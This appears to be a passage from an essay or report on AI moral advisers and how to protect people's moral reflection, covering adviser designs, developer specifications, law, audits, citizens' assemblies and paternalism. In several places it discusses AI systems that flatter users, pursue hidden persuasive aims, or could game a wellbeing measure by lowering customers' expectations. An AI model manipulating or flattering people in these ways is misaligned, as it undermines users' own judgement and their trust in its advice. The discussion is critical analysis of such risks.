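*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an adviser that applies its user's own principles. It is meant for people who fall short of their own standards for lack of time or information, such as a shopper who cares about hens but chooses eggs by the picture on the box. The adviser would gather the facts, weigh them by the user's criteria, and rank the options. If the user can't state her criteria, it would ask what she thinks about various cases and infer them from her answers. Its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do."

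Suppose the adviser scores two options for Ruth from 0 to 10 on three things she cares about, and Ruth then says how much each of the three should count.

| Option | His safety | His wishes | Her family's time | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Own house, with daily carers | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

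The scores are invented, but real decisions pose the same difficulty. Hardly anyone knows whether her father's safety counts for 50% or 40% of her decision, and here the recommendation depends on it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change, and that they may hold some values without recognising them.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to seem wrong to the user, and they see this as a benefit. A utilitarian whose adviser tells him to give away half his income might give a third instead, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers doubt that most users would think so hard. Once Ruth has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result. She doesn't have to understand how her values led to it, so without the adviser she might decide no better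 than before. Researchers could test this by taking the adviser away after six months and giving its users a new dilemma, but both papers rely on arguments from principle and include no such trial.

Lara and Deckers would have the adviser ask questions instead, as Socrates did. Ruth gives the first answer and the last one. She might start by saying that her father should move because he would be safe. *Rage against the authority machines* lists the jobs of such an adviser, and each suggests a question for her:

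- Facts: do people like him fall less often in the homes she is considering?
- Concepts: does "safe" mean free from injury, or does it include not being frightened?
- Logic: she once defended an uncle's right to refuse surgery, so what is different here?
- Bias: is the shock of his latest fall weighing on her more than everything he still manages at home?
- Action: if she does decide to move him, how will she tell him?

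*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) adds an exercise in imagining how other people think and feel, such as a user imagining what her father's first night in the home would be like. Lara admits that many users will find the questioning unpleasant, and that only people who already value an examined life are likely to keep it up. This is a serious weakness, since the people most likely to defer to an AI system are probably the least likely to choose one that keeps asking them questions.

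An adviser could also present several moral outlooks. Lara and Deckers describe an early teaching program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time the program asked whether doctors should let him die, then showed material that might change the user's mind. Ruth's adviser could give her a utilitarian's answer, which counts her exhaustion as well as her father's fear, and a Confucian's, which starts from what children owe their parents. A third answer might come from someone who thinks her father's refusal settles the matter as long as he understands the risks. She would learn something useful if all three recommended trying daily carers first, but if they disagreed, she might pick the one that suited her.

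The most cautious design is an adviser that makes no moral judgments. It would give Ruth inspection reports and prices, explain how doctors assess whether her father can decide for himself, suggest that she talk to her brother, and leave the rest to her. Such an adviser can't persuade her of a bad moral theory, but it also can't correct a mistake that one good question would expose, as the question about the drowning child exposed the mistake the teacher's colleague had made.

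An adviser could combine these designs by asking for Ruth's view, questioning it, showing her how people with other outlooks would answer, and giving its own opinion only if she still wants one.

### Seven rules and what they cost

Developers could limit how the adviser influences people, whatever its design. Most of the evidence on these limits comes from experiments done for other purposes.

One rule would forbid the adviser from having a hidden persuasive aim, as the Hong Kong chatbot did when it moved people's moral ratings. Only requiring the adviser to disclose its aim would do less, since slanted writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning. A strict ban would also rule out some well-meant influence. Giubilini and Savulescu hope their adviser might become "perhaps even persuader". Lara imagines a Socratic assistant that learns to teach precision better by leaving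 a user's muddled concepts uncorrected and following his argument to its end. The user would not know about this tactic unless the assistant told him, and telling him might spoil it.

The rule also needs a definition of manipulation that covers methods nobody has seen before. Carlsmith notes that when an AI system is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often ask people. This helps less with questions about manipulation, because the way it asks might itself be manipulative. He considers the problem urgent because researchers will rely on advanced AI for safety work and need it not to manipulate them.

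An AI adviser could be required to present the strongest opposing case. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, telling academics to consider both sides did not help, but the academics had to think of the arguments themselves. An AI system can supply better ones. When older adults read an AI-generated counterargument, about a third of them reversed their verdict on a trolley case. This shows that the rule would have an effect, but not that the effect would be good, because a strong counterargument can also persuade someone to give up a sound view. The rule could also make a settled question look open. If Ruth asks whether she may secretly spend her father's savings on herself, she does not need the best case for doing so. Someone would therefore have to decide which questions the rule covers.

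Developers can check an adviser's stated confidence about facts, such as the chance of another fall, against what happens, as forecasters do with rain. Nobody can check a moral judgment like "I am 70% sure that you should move him" this way, so the adviser should state its factual and moral confidence separately. Even then, the moral figure may do harm. In experiments by Landes and colleagues, people found advice without reasons as persuasive as advice with good ones, so they might treat a percentage as another sign of authority. Developers could easily test this by giving random groups the same advice with a high figure, a low figure or none, and counting how many people follow it.

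An adviser could ask for the user's view before giving its own. If Ruth writes down her answer before she sees the adviser's, she can tell whether she has changed her mind, and her judgement remains an independent check on the adviser's. But a sycophantic system will adjust its advice to what she wrote. She may also feel bound to defend her answer, as the Swedes defended answers they had never given. Developers could reduce the sycophancy by hiding her answer from the system until it has produced its own, but that answer couldn't respond to her reasons.

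**Limits on personal tailoring.** Lara borrows the word "hypernudging" for systems that learn from a person's past behaviour and keep rearranging her options to steer her. A workable rule against this would let an adviser use facts about a person's situation but not records of what has persuaded her before. Ruth's adviser needs to know about her father's health and her finances, but not that she gives way whenever someone mentions her late mother. The drawback is that good teachers also use such records, to find explanations their pupils can follow. Lara and Deckers even want their assistant to monitor the user's body and state of mind so that it can warn her when she is in no condition to decide, though a manipulator would want the same data.

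An AI adviser could suggest a pause before an irreversible choice. The fifteen-second wait in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment made no difference. A longer pause is more likely to help if the person learns something during it. Before selling her father's house, for example, Ruth could arrange a two-week stay for him to see whether he settles in. But he could fall again while she waits, so the adviser should not treat delay as the safe choice.

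**Training on later judgement.** Users rate risky conversations more favourably than average, so a developer who trains on instant ratings may reward the wrong advice. One general reason, given in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), is that a preference can express a value, an impulse, an addiction or pressure from other people, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Asking Ruth a year later what she thinks of the advice would at least filter out passing impulses.

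But many users won't reply, and those who do may be unrepresentative. Suppose half of all users regret the advice they followed, and 10% of those with regrets answer the survey, compared with 20% of the satisfied users. The developer would then see a regret rate of 33% instead of 50%. The ratings would also arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had withdrawn it from ChatGPT by the following February, according to its *Model Release Notes*, so a rating given after a year could only have improved a later model. And if the advice changed Ruth's values, her later approval would partly reflect that change.

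### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI promises in it not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The edition of October 2025 ranks instructions at five levels:

1. *Root* rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. *System* rules, which only OpenAI can change.
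3. *Developer* instructions, from companies that build products on the model.
4. *User* instructions.
5. *Guidelines*, which the context of a conversation can override.

OpenAI says it prefers to put as many of its instructions as possible at the lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. It made an exception in the October edition, which, according to the release notes, added a root-level section discouraging behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. A month earlier, OpenAI had added a principle that AI agents should prefer actions that can be undone. This is close to the rule about pauses, but it covers what the AI does, not what Ruth does on its advice. OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. The August changes deal with teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in users' questions, and being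 clear about what the assistant can and can't do.

*Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that OpenAI's models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions even when some people would dislike the result, citing the value of human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

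These promises are weakest when another company uses OpenAI's models to run its own service. Suppose a chain of care homes builds an advice service on an OpenAI model. The chain's instructions outrank Ruth's, and she may not know they exist. OpenAI promises that people will be able to see the important rules behind its models' behaviour, and that personalisation will not override any rule above the level of a guideline. Both promises apply to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other companies to keep them but does not require it. Its ban on manipulation covers every use of its models, so Ruth's protection would depend on whether an instruction such as "always mention the danger of falls first" counts as manipulation.

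Edelman and colleagues object more broadly to documents of this kind. They argue that values written as ordinary text depend on how a language model happens to interpret them, so developers have to keep patching the text when vague principles fail in new situations. They prefer structured descriptions of what people value and why, but concede that these are still mostly theoretical.

Anthropic also has a document like this, a constitution for Claude. Sharma and colleagues report that developers now often generate training data from such texts, although human feedback is still central. A model may therefore learn from written instructions not to flatter people and also from ratings by people who liked being flattered.

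OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the document. OpenAI published these tests itself, so they are no substitute for an outside check. Outsiders could run one fairly cheaply. They could put Ruth's question to a model a thousand times, with half the versions hinting that she wants to move her father and half hinting that she doesn't, and count how often the advice follows the hint. They could then repeat the test with hidden instructions from an imaginary care-home company.

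Lyu and colleagues did something similar for another purpose when they got GPT-4o to argue for a single moral theory. Their work shows that a model's behaviour in ChatGPT is a poor guide to what it will do under someone else's instructions. Using GPT-4o this way was not clearly a breach, since OpenAI lets other companies override many of its defaults and the model is older than the current text.

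### Where every design has trouble

Even a neutral adviser has to choose its words. "Can he live safely at home?" and "Must he leave his home?" ask about the same decision, but the philosophers who read about a deadly disease showed how much such wording can matter. Lara wants the Socratic assistant to be neutral about moral principles and strict only about good reasoning, but its choice of words still affects whether Ruth first imagines her father's loneliness in the home or her children's evenings without her. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to judge whether a user's view is ethically plausible, which brings in some moral content. The adviser could ask the main question in two ways and tell Ruth if her answer changes. This takes longer and only detects the effects of wording that somebody thought to vary.

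Many users will want a verdict. Sharma and colleagues ask whether deference leads a person to judgements that don't fit her own values. They don't regard it as harmful in itself, because children reasonably defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to follow someone else. If Ruth has given her view and answered the objections, hearing the adviser's opinion is unlikely to do much damage, especially if the adviser also gives the best argument against it. If the adviser refuses, she can ask another system that will answer immediately. The hard part is that a user who knows a verdict is coming may rush through the questions to reach it.

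Cruel users are a problem for any adviser that serves only its user's values. Suppose a son wants to punish his father by putting him in the worst care home he can legally find. An adviser that applied the son's criteria would rank the most neglectful home first. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of experts choose "moral filters" to stop the adviser from recommending things like killing or stealing. They argue that this requires no agreement about moral truth, since liberal societies already enforce such limits on everyone. They accept that the filters would sometimes be wrong, for instance when theft is the only way to save someone from starving.

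The son's plan is legal, so filters this coarse would miss it. Finer ones would require the panel to rule on questions that reasonable people dispute. Socratic questions might help if he has never imagined living in such a place himself, but he would be consistent if he replied that he would deserve the same treatment. An adviser that declined to judge would not give him a recommendation, but he could work out which home to choose from the inspection reports alone. The father isn't the user, so protecting him requires a rule that gives weight to people outside the conversation. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest letting relatives share an adviser, which could help because it would take account of their values in choices that affect them. The father could then record his wishes while he is still able to, though his son would have to agree to share the adviser.

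Finally, a small bias matters more when one adviser serves many people. Suppose 200,000 families ask the same system about a care home, and a quarter of the cases are so finely balanced that the first question decides them. If the system always asks about falls first, 50,000 parents will move. If it picks at random whether to ask first about falls or the parent's wishes, about 25,000 will move and 25,000 will stay. Each decision is as arbitrary as before, but the errors are no longer all in the same direction. However, two families with identical problems may get different advice, which will seem unfair to them. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that advisers could learn from the choices of other users with similar values. That might undo the benefit of the random order, because whichever choice happened to become slightly more common would shape the advice given to the next family.

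## Which institutions could protect a society's moral debate from AI influence?

AI systems could weaken a society's moral debate without noticeably harming any one user. Suppose 300 million people's opinions about an accepted practice follow a bell curve, and everyone consults AI systems that move each opinion a tenth of the way towards the average. Individual opinions shift by 8% of a standard deviation on average, which is less than the effect of China's new textbooks. The population's average stays the same, but far fewer people still object strongly to the practice.

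| Strength of objection, in standard deviations from the average | People before | People after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 6.8 million | 3.9 million | 42% |
| At least 3 | 405,000 | 129,000 | 68% |
| At least 4 | 9,500 | 1,300 | 86% |

If the practice is as wrong as slavery was, the society has lost most of the people likely to start a campaign against it. But the same pull would also reduce the number of fanatics, and real dissenters are probably more stubborn than the calculation assumes. Sycophantic systems may also have the opposite effect, since they can make people more confident in what they already think.

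There is some evidence that AI makes language more uniform. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues put open-ended requests to dozens of language models and found that models from different companies often gave similar answers. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that writers given story ideas by AI wrote stories that readers liked better but that were more alike. Neither study measured moral opinions, so the narrowing in the table is still a hypothesis.

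### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. It covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The teacher's chatbot would probably escape the ban, because it only gave her the argument she asked for. An AI system that slightly shifted everyone's views would be even harder to prosecute. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could shield its own propaganda from the ban by classifying it as national security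 work.

China's rules on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required companies to train these services on data that reflects "core socialist values". Under the draft, the same regulator would both protect users from companies and decide which values the companies' products teach.

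In the United States, New York has required since November 2025 that companion chatbots regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar disclosure when a user could mistake the chatbot for a person, adds reminders for minors to take breaks, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These are sensible protections against dependence and self-harm, but they hardly limit how a companion may influence its user's moral views. Reminders may not do much to reduce that influence, since slanted writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning. Companies can also lobby for a definition of "companion" that excludes their products.

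### Measuring influence from outside

A regulator enforcing a ban on manipulation needs a way to measure it. Auditors could run persuasion experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, with a neutral chat for comparison. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, an audit needs about 2,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of two points, but only about 700 per group to have the same chance of detecting a 10% fall in the spread of opinion. An auditor who compares only the averages would miss that fall, however large the sample.

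Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of their own products, but they choose what to test and what to release. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter with very large online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. But each platform chooses its auditor, who may want to be hired again.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by others. This made the auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits. Audits of AI could copy this arrangement, although slant in an AI's answers is harder to measure than pollution.

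### Choice, AI-free debate and slower adoption

If several companies own the leading AI systems, no single owner can push everyone the same way. German law applies this reasoning to television, presuming that a broadcaster dominates public opinion once its channels reach 30% of viewing. A similar limit for AI would have to count the underlying models, because one model can run dozens of apps under different names. Even separate models may give much the same advice, as Jiang's results suggest. People can also choose a system that agrees with them, which would preserve a variety of views in the society but mean that each person hears fewer objections.

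Another safeguard is to keep some debates free of AI, though this is difficult online. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, people rated AI imitations of speakers on the BBC programme *Question Time* above the speakers' actual words. Moderators therefore can't expect to recognise AI by reading. They could check everyone's identity, but whoever runs the checks could use them to exclude critics. Meeting in a room and leaving phones outside is easier. People will still arrive with views they formed while talking to AI, but they will have to defend them to neighbours who may have formed theirs in other ways.

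Governments can also introduce AI more slowly in places that shape values, such as schools. If a country gave AI tutors to a third of its school districts each year, researchers could compare pupils' opinions as they did with China's textbooks, and the country could withdraw the tutors before every child had used one. An expiry date on the programme would force the government to decide again whether to continue it. Such dates can become a formality, though. The United States Congress put one on several surveillance powers in 2001 and then renewed them repeatedly until 2020. A company that sells AI tutors could make renewal almost automatic by letting schools become dependent on its product.

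Delay also has drawbacks. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Americans used public consultations to revise the formula for allocating donated kidneys after complaints that it was unfair. Patients and doctors praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot to hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports that there have been more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. Ireland's assembly had 99 ordinary members. In 2017, 64% of those who voted recommended allowing abortion for any reason, and the following year 66% of voters in a referendum voted to remove the constitutional ban.

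An assembly gives people time to reflect and exposes them to views that their AI systems might not mention. But an assembly of 100 has less than a one-in-ten chance of including anyone with a view that only one person in a thousand holds, so organisers have to invite dissenters as witnesses to hear the rarest objections. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out that only a few dozen people can take part at once and most citizens never get an invitation.

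Governments can control a citizens' assembly by choosing its question and experts and by deciding what happens to its advice. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "unfiltered". The members made 149 proposals, and his government dropped or weakened many of them.

AI can help with the practical side of such meetings without writing their conclusions. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* reports on online discussions in six middle-income countries, each lasting about ten hours over two days. Software managed the speaking queue in groups of eight to ten, encouraged quiet members to talk and intervened when people were rude. *Eighteen months in democratic commons charts a path for bias aware AI* describes a consultation tool from the company Make.org in which AI only asks neutral follow-up questions. Both tools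 leave the substance to people, although the order of speakers and the choice of questions can still affect what a group concludes.

### An AI mediator

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does write the group's conclusions. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
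2. A language model drafts possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the most promising ones.
4. The members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the members vote again.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a rival mediator, and the others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had some training and the promise of a bonus but no round of criticism. The AI's statements were also about 20% longer, though people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found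 the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

The criticisms improved the result. Between 64% and 68% of choices favoured the revised statement over the original. To check that people weren't just rewarding their own extra effort, the researchers had some revisions written by a version of the system that never saw the criticisms. Groups ranked those revisions lower.

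Members also agreed with one another more after AI mediation, but not after only reading each other's opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample, separate groups tended to shift in the same direction on controversial questions. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI's statements did not explain these shifts, and concluded that deliberation had helped shared views emerge.

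They may be right, since people who hear good reasons should often move the same way. But a single mediator serving a whole country would produce the same pattern if it were slowly removing the rare objectors in the table. Researchers could help to tell these explanations apart by giving similar groups mediators built from different companies' models. If the groups still moved the same way, the reasons would be a more likely cause than the mediator, though the models might share a bias. AI can also improve a discussion without bringing opinions closer. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested rewordings during online political arguments. People whose partner had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and participants' policy positions didn't change.

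### Who chooses the mediator's aims?

The voting rule inside an AI mediator can decide which view wins. Suppose four members of a group rate statement A at 7 and the fifth rates it at 1. Statement B gets four 5s and a 4. A rule based on the total picks A, 29 to 24, but a rule based only on the lowest rating picks B. Both kinds of rule were tested in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine. The current version uses rankings, partly because people can exaggerate a rating to get their way.

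After the round of criticism, the machine gave minority views disproportionate weight. This could protect dissenters, but an organised lobby could exploit it by coaching its members to write forceful criticisms. Tessler and colleagues warn that the system may misread people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct its predictions.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that DeepMind made the most important choices before anyone took part. The designers chose agreement as the goal and had people write alone instead of talking to each other. A language model proposed the questions from a few examples, and the designers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Some of the questions a society most needs to argue about would probably provoke such comments. He adds that such research may serve as marketing for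 Google, because people who see AI as good for democracy are less likely to demand regulation. Outsiders therefore have a reason to check the results, and they can because the questions and data are public.

The machine is named after Habermas, but *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus.

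A developer could ask the public what its systems should aim for, but it would still choose how to ask. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared largely unstated assumptions. They recommend that people outside the technology industry also organise participation. An elected body could choose and publish the mediator's voting rule, but a governing party might choose the rule that suits it.

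These choices would matter more if the system handled larger groups. So far, its designers have tested it with up to five people at a time. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time. Participants could read the statement at every stage and check it for invented opinions, which would be hard to do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But minority views could be lost. If 30% of people hold a view and sit at random, they will be a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table passed on only its majority's view, the minority's view would almost certainly be gone after the next stage. The designers also worry that a system built to win approval from very large groups will write bland statements.

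*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people who lack the time to read, write and return to a discussion. This might let many more people participate. But if the aim is to help a society reflect on its values, people who delegate the discussion miss most of the benefit. Whoever builds the representatives also gains influence over what those representatives concede.

### Full-stack alignment

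Even a well-run assembly can't do much about a company that earns more when people spend longer online. Edelman and colleagues propose *full-stack alignment*, aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time. In their example, a social media user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures engagement, managers count daily users and investors look at quarterly revenue. An AI system could therefore do exactly what the company wants and still fail the user.

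They propose replacing such measures with *thick models of value*, structured descriptions of what people care about and why. In one early example, an AI system interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer. Someone who begins by citing the Bible may end up caring whether the girl can talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would become wiser. A program combines these judgements into a *moral graph*, which shows the values people consider wisest in each situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

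Edelman and colleagues also want to use such models to change markets and governments. An intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how well their lives went, instead of how long they used its product. AI representatives could negotiate over a fast-moving corporate plan for the people it affects, and give reasons that those people could inspect.

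*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the most cited alignment papers, gives the diagnosis some support. It set out to classify the ideas of value behind those papers, on the assumption that they would engage with human values, and later added a question about whether they did so at all.

The remedy is more doubtful. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, the host asked Joe Edelman whether the people who write a grammar for values might smuggle in their own. Edelman answered that one can test the grammar by checking that it can express the values people already have and can't express things that aren't values. But somebody has to decide what counts as a value for that test. A believer might say that obeying scripture is her deepest value, but in the interview that answer is a starting point for finding something else.

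Edelman also said that people who start the interview by calling abortion murder often describe what matters to them very differently within five to eight minutes. He takes this as a sign that the interview reaches their real values. But the Hong Kong chatbot changed people's moral ratings in five minutes, so the interview may be changing some values instead of uncovering them. Repeating the interviews with a neutral human interviewer, and again a few months later, would help show which is happening.

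Other critics doubt that all values fit together. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that some conflicts between values can't be resolved without giving up something important, so any system that acts must impose a ranking that the values don't supply. Edelman and colleagues hope that people can often find a broader value that settles a conflict. For example, respect for a listener might settle a clash between honesty and tact. This works for some conflicts, but it is harder to see what broader value would satisfy both sides on abortion.

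Companies could also capture the new measures. If an AI company's income depends on how well its customers say their lives are going, it can earn more by improving their lives or by lowering their expectations. Carroll and colleagues' model shows why a system that plans far enough ahead might change the customers' expectations. Edelman and colleagues recognise that a measure of flourishing must resist manipulation, but nobody has yet built one that does.

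## Is protecting people's reflection paternalistic?

Anyone who limits how AI systems may influence people is partly deciding what those people will hear. Many of them never asked for protection, and some would refuse it. Critics call this paternalism, a word that can be a description or an accusation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines it as a description. On his account, an act towards another person is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

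- It interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
- She has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

The third condition excludes rules meant mainly to protect other people. An airline that forbids its pilots to drink before flying does so mainly for the passengers' sake. A company might also forbid the staff who oversee its AI systems to take moral advice from those systems. The rule might be unwise, but it would not be paternalistic, because it would protect everyone the systems affect. The charge of paternalism applies mainly to safeguards for ordinary users, such as the teacher who stopped supporting her mother.

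*Epistemic paternalism* is interfering with how a person investigates a question, to improve her beliefs, without consulting her. Judges practise it when they keep a defendant's earlier crimes from a jury. Alvin Goldman described it in 1991, according to Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, as protection by someone more reliable, which stops the protected person from using her own judgement in the way she thinks best. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) defends the practice on the grounds that we can't rely on ourselves to improve our beliefs. He would allow it only if the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit and no other kind of reason counts against it. Few AI safeguards could pass that test today. Making people read the best opposing argument, for example, would probably lead some of them to abandon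 sound views.

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks what could justify interfering with people to improve their beliefs. If the reason is that better beliefs improve people's lives, a guardian should sometimes prefer false beliefs, since a placebo may work only if the patient is deceived. If the reason is that better beliefs are valuable in themselves, Bullock finds it implausible that this could justify interfering with a competent adult. People who want to protect reflection have a similar problem. The teacher might be happier if nobody mentioned the drowning child to her. Anyone who mentions it must either think that living by principles she really holds matters more than her comfort, or be acting for her mother's sake.

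### Four objections

Adults take moral advice from priests, astrologers, novelists and friends with poor judgement, and nobody needs a licence to give it. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people may compel an adult only to stop him from harming someone else, not to improve his health or character. Mill allowed people to reason with him, persuade him or beg him, but counted the pressure of public opinion as a kind of compulsion. He made an exception for children. On this view, withholding an argument from a woman because she might believe it treats her as a child. *Paternalism at a Distance* adds the worry that policymakers who think they can do better for citizens may also consider themselves superior to them.

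The people protecting others' reflection are also as fallible as the people they protect. Mill observed that everyone knows he can be wrong but few take precautions against it, and that rulers used to deference are especially confident. A panel of ethicists would not solve this, since the order in which two trolley cases are presented sways ethics professors too. Croce doubts that expertise qualifies anyone to interfere. He imagines a brilliant mathematician who advises a younger colleague to work through a solved problem from the beginning, then forgets and blurts out the answer a week later. Similarly, an AI engineer could understand a model thoroughly and still not know what its user needs to work out for herself.

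A third objection is that people guarding against "corruption" can apply the word to whatever they dislike. In experiments that Fox and Tannenbaum published in 2015, people on the political left supported nudges, or gentle steering, when the examples had liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when the aims were conservative. People on the right did the reverse. In the 1830s several Southern states made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writings, and their legislators could have used a law against corrupting arguments for the same purpose.

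Finally, restricting persuasion also restricts moral learning. Suppose a filter stops 80% of manipulative moral arguments and 20% of honest ones. If one argument in twenty is manipulative, the filter stops 40 manipulative arguments and 190 honest ones out of every 1,000. Those 190 could easily include the question that made the teacher's colleague give up a bad principle.

### Testing the replies

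Defenders can answer that stopping manipulation protects choice. Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Philosophers call this view *soft paternalism*, and *hard paternalism* is the view that we may sometimes stop him anyway. The defenders' answer works well for the savers whom a lender's messages shame into borrowing, because they don't know who paid for the messages and can take that into account once they are told. It doesn't work for a man who enjoys his AI companion's flattery, because he already knows that it flatters him.

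A defender could say that flattery will eventually destroy the man's ability to choose. Mill argued similarly against letting people sell themselves into slavery, since the sale would end the freedom that gives us reason to respect their choices. But the comparison requires evidence that the man is losing the ability to reconsider, and nobody has measured what years of flattery do. For now, the argument is a better reason to tell him about the danger than to take the companion away.

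People can also bind themselves in advance. In a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree today to put part of their future pay rises into savings. A user could tell her AI adviser to question her before it gives any moral verdict. Because she consents, the arrangement isn't paternalistic. But suppose Ruth sets this rule in January, and in March, exhausted after another of her father's falls, she orders the adviser to skip the questions. If it obeys immediately, the rule is useless, and if it refuses, it overrules the person who is now asking. She could partly avoid this problem by deciding in January that cancelling the rule will take 24 hours. Binding herself for life would be more dangerous. The believer who blocks every message that might change his values also binds himself, and he may never find out that he was wrong.

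Some philosophers instead appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that an interference is justified if everyone would agree to it if they had suitable knowledge and motives. This is weaker protection than Ruth's actual consent, because the guardian who wants to interfere also judges whether people would agree.

A rule about process can affect some people more than others even if it applies to everyone. This weakens another reply, that such rules need not favour any outcome. A rule against deception applies equally to a slave trader and an abolitionist, but it would forbid an abolitionist to pose as a merchant to get aboard a slave ship and record the conditions there. It would also forbid traders to lie about those conditions, so it might help the abolitionists overall, but we can't tell from its neutral wording which effect would be larger. Likewise, a rule that everyone must hear the opposing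 case is harder on someone whose religion values obedience than on someone who enjoys arguing.

Process rules can therefore be neutral in their aim but not in their effects. Fox and Tannenbaum's experiments suggest a way to check the aim. Researchers could ask the people who write the rules to judge a technique, give half of them a version with the politics reversed, and compare the verdicts. Writing the rules before anyone knows whom they will affect would also help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but makes exceptions where errors would be very serious or individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Both conditions seem to hold for people who protect other people's values.

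Defenders can also point out that AI developers already shape how users think, so doing nothing is not neutral. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made this argument about cafeterias. Students tend to take food at eye level, and the manager has to put something there. Similarly, a chatbot has to answer a moral question somehow, and a developer who trains it on instant ratings has already made a choice that may favour flattery. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* argues that publishing the constitution lets people see which behaviour the company intends and make informed choices.

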